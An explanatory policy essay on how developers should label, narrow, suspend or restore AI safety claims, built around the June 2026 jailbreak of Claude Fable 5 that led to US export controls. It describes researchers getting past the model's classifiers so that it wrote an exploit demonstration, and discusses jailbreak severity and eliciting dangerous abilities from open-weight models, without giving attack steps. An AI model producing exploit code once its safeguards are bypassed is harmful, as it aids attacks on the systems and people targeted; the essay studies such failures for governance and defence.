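Triggers and deadlines determine when a developer must recheck a safety claim, but not how readers should treat the claim in the meantime or what should happen to the model. The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how damaging it can be to decide both during a crisis.

### Five statuses for a claim

A claim under review deserves more trust than a disproved one, so the single label "lapsed" is too coarse. Five statuses would cover most cases.

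| Status | When it applies | What readers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | A trigger has occurred and the claimant is retesting | Continue existing uses, but start no new ones that depend on the claim |
| Suspended | The claimant has missed a deadline or the backstop date, or has strong but unconfirmed evidence of failure | Act as if nobody had made the claim |
| Narrowed | The claim has failed for some subjects, settings or attackers but holds for others | Rely only on the new wording |
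| Withdrawn | A retest has disproved the claim, or the claimant no longer supports it | Stop relying on it for good |
| Replaced | A new claim with its own tests and dates has taken over | Check whether the new claim is weaker |

A reassessment can also confirm a claim, which then gets a later attack cut-off date. Developers could publish all of these changes in dated status statements like those from software suppliers, which mark a claim under review as "under investigation".

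Suspension lets a developer stop vouching for a claim without admitting that it is false. Without that option, an unsure developer must either leave the claim up or withdraw it, and will usually leave it up.

Narrowing a claim requires evidence too. If a bounty participant breaks the invented Heron 4 in 25 hours, its developer can't just change "40 hours" to "25" in the claim, because one person's 25-hour break doesn't show that nobody could do it in ten.

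A replacement claim can be weaker than the original in ways readers may miss. Anthropic's June claim was about "universal" jailbreaks, and its September claim was about "critical severity" ones. Anthropic's example of a critical severity jailbreak is one that is universal, easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak known only to its finder would refute the June claim but probably not the September one. Developers should explain such differences when they announce a replacement.

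### What happens to the model

The status of a claim does not determine what to do with the model, and a more serious finding can have a milder consequence. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI responded by updating the safeguards. In June, a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow led to the loss of all public access to Fable 5.

When a claim lapses, the mildest response is to notify customers. A developer can also tighten its classifiers, send risky requests to a weaker model, limit some abilities to verified users, or take the model offline. CNAS lists a similar range and argues that higher risk calls for a stronger and faster response. It adds that governments can protect the likely targets, for example by better securing systems that a jailbroken model might attack.

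The right measure depends on how much harm the jailbreak could do before a fix is ready and how much the measure would disrupt ordinary users. A developer should choose the measures it is likely to need before release, while it has time to test them. Otherwise, its only quick option may be to turn everything off.

### Fable 5, from release to redeployment

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Its launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifiers also check for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic set them cautiously and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said it would keep all traffic for 30 days to help investigate attacks.

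In the post, Anthropic reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The post also disclosed UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak, but only the system card explained that most of the bug bounty attempts had been on Opus 4.8. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

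If Anthropic and the government had agreed on a list of triggers for reassessment at this point, both would have known whether a narrow jailbreak reopened the approval. Whether officials would have accepted such a list, or kept to it, is conjecture.

Within three days, the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic says Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and written code showing how to exploit one. CNAS reports that the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

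The trigger clause proposed for Heron 4 would have been too slow to help. It allows five working days to decide whether a report triggers reassessment, but the government's order came three days after launch. A clause for a model this capable would need to require a provisional answer within a day or so, perhaps with a temporary restriction on the disputed ability.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the order in a letter on Friday 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were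 necessary.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. In *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that lost access to Fable 5 at 9:59 pm, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived. A system for verifying users might have kept the model available to some of them. Such a system would have had to come from planning for restrictions, since better wording in the system card would not have provided it.

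The government explained the order mainly after issuing it. On 14 June, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

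Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak had revealed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company warned that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government treated every such finding as grounds for a recall. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

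Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Willison quotes, reviewed the report unpaid at Anthropic's request and also concluded that the model had been doing ordinary defensive work. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't fully compare the two cases. Officials had some grounds for caution, because they had only days to judge a new bypass and knew that UK AISI was making progress towards a broader one.

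A severity scale might have helped most at this stage. Anthropic's draft scale, published only in July, gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools. With that scale, both sides could have concentrated on whether weaker models could do the same work, which testers can check in a few days. But Anthropic had already said on 12 June that weaker models could, and the controls lasted until 30 June, so the government needed the answer from someone it trusted.

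The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, was an obvious candidate for judge. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If both sides had agreed before launch to let CAISI judge, it might have reached a verdict in the first week. But Kessler maintained that the department needed no interagency review to issue the order, and a private agreement on a judge could not have bound the department. If officials had mainly lost trust in the company, a technical verdict might not have satisfied them either.

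On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government had approved its users. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic had already set a wide safety margin at launch, and the new classifier blocked even more harmless coding and debugging requests.

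It is unclear what persuaded the government to lift the controls. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), who saw Lutnick's letter for Reuters, report that Anthropic had also agreed to work on security protocols and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change". This trigger is too vague for Anthropic or its customers to tell which changes would count.

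Anthropic published no statuses for its claims during the episode. The table shows how the five labels could have applied to three of them.

| Claim at launch | Possible status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have found no universal jailbreak | Under review, then confirmed | The reported jailbreak was narrow, by Anthropic's account, and the company repeated the claim on 30 June |
| The classifiers stop Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks | Narrowed to the benchmark tests behind it | The Amazon researchers obtained one demonstration of an exploit |
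| Fable 5 helps hackers no more than Opus 4.8 does | Under review, then confirmed for the tasks in the report | Opus 4.8 could do the same work |

Under the looser rules for Fable 5.1 in September, much of what the Amazon researchers had obtained through a bypass became ordinary use.

### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that power. If a claim about the model later fails, the developer can post a warning, stop offering the download and release a safer version, but it can't remove the copies people already have. Those who want the dangerous ability have the least reason to adopt the safer version.

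Claims about safeguards provide little assurance for open-weight models, because anyone can remove the safeguards. The useful claim is that the model lacks dangerous abilities. Testing it requires experts to first retrain the model to try to bring those abilities out. Better elicitation methods can overturn the claim, so the developer has to include a safety margin for future methods before releasing the model.

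Suppose experts can get a model to complete a dangerous task in 4% of attempts, and the developer considers 20% unacceptable. If better methods double the success rate every year, it will reach 20% after log₂(20/4), or about 2.3 years. The developer of a hosted model could review the claim each year, see a rate of 16% after two years and restrict access in time. A developer that publishes the weights can't restrict access later, so if the ability would remain dangerous for five years, the rate at release has to be below 20%/2⁵, or about 0.6%.

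Nobody knows how fast these methods will improve for a particular model, so a cautious developer would want a larger margin. Before publishing the weights, it could also offer the model through an API for several months and let outside experts retrain it under supervision. If they found a serious problem, the developer could still keep the weights private. This would not protect against methods that people discover after publication.

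Published weights make claims easier to check. Outsiders can retest the model whenever they like, and the developer can't block them or change the system without telling them. A false claim may be discovered sooner, though the developer can do less about it.

Turning off a hosted model protects very little if anyone can download another model that already does what a jailbreak unlocks. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's comparison, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters that it remained unclear how the US government would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker guardrails.

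### Who should decide

The developer has the logs, knows the safeguards, and can act fastest, but it also has the most to lose from admitting failure. A sensible rule would let a developer lower the status of its own claim at any time without permission, but require an outside evaluator to agree before restoring it. The evaluator would also settle disputes over whether a trigger had occurred.

An outside evaluator needs guaranteed access to reassess a safety claim. In September, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, UK AISI did not get to test Anthropic's newest model before launch, although it had worked closely with the company on earlier ones. A developer that can choose a different evaluator for each model can avoid a strict one. The safety claim should therefore name the evaluator and promise it access for as long as the claim is in force.

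Only a government can compel a company to restrict a model, and it may have intelligence about attackers that it can't share. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it follows a transparent, fair process set out in law. The June order fell well short of that. Just Security notes that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to single companies. When another member raised a concern about voluntary cooperation, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

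CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to assess jailbreaks and leave the decision to other officials. That separation would help, but CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order. If the government approved a model before release, it also has an earlier judgement to defend. Publishing CAISI's findings, with the attack method removed, would let others check them.

An emergency order could also expire, for example after 14 days, unless a technical body confirmed that the jailbreak was serious enough to justify it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a 14-day limit would have forced a public decision before they ended. A fixed limit might lead officials to confirm an order without enough evidence, which is another reason to publish the findings.

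### Telling the people who relied on the claim

Anthropic quickly told people that they had lost access to Fable 5. It put a notice at the top of the launch post on 12 June, and software that tried to use the model received an error message that recommended Opus 4.8 and linked to an explanation. But Anthropic did not attach a similar notice to the claims about the safeguards, so a business that had chosen Fable 5 because of those claims was not told which of them still held.

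The developer should tell people directly when a claim's status changes. It can email its API customers. Cloud companies that resell the model can pass the notice on, and businesses that build products on it can tell their users. A permanent status page would serve readers who find the claim quoted in a paper or an old blog post, which the developer may be unable to edit. Every copy of the claim that the developer publishes should link to that page.

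The notice can be short. For Heron 4, it might read: "On 8 June we suspended our claim that skilled people would need at least 40 hours to jailbreak Heron 4 for hacking tasks. Until further notice, turn off code execution for users you have not verified. We will publish the result of our retest by 1 July." This notice includes the claim, its new status and what customers should do, without describing the attack.

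Customers also need to hear when a lapsed claim takes effect again. Otherwise, some will keep restrictions they no longer need, while others will assume a problem has gone away because they have heard nothing more about it.

### Does a public lapse help attackers?

Like the NSA's guidance in December, a suspended claim hints at where somebody has found a weakness, which can save an attacker time.

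The notice usually reveals less than this objection suggests. Anthropic already says publicly that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible, so attackers can assume a weakness exists without a notice. Finding the weakness is harder, and took UK AISI months in the case of its February attack. Withholding the notice may not keep the method secret, either. A description of the Fable 5 jailbreak reached the press within four days of the order, and customers had little official information to compare it with.

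Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This argument applies only partly to jailbreaks, because customers can't repair someone else's AI model the way they can install a patch for a flawed program. They can still turn off risky features or watch more closely for misuse, and they don't need to know how the attack works to do either.

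The developer of a hosted model can also reduce the risk by restricting the affected ability before announcing the claim's change of status, so that attackers learn of a weakness they can no longer easily use. If a repair will take only a few days, a short delay in the announcement is reasonable. The outside evaluator should approve the delay and set its end date, because the developer could otherwise use security as an excuse for leaving a false claim in place.

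The objection is strongest for models with public weights, because the developer can't fix the weakness before announcing it. Warning the likely targets privately first would give them time to prepare. The public notice should still follow, since people who run the model have no other way to learn that the claim has failed.
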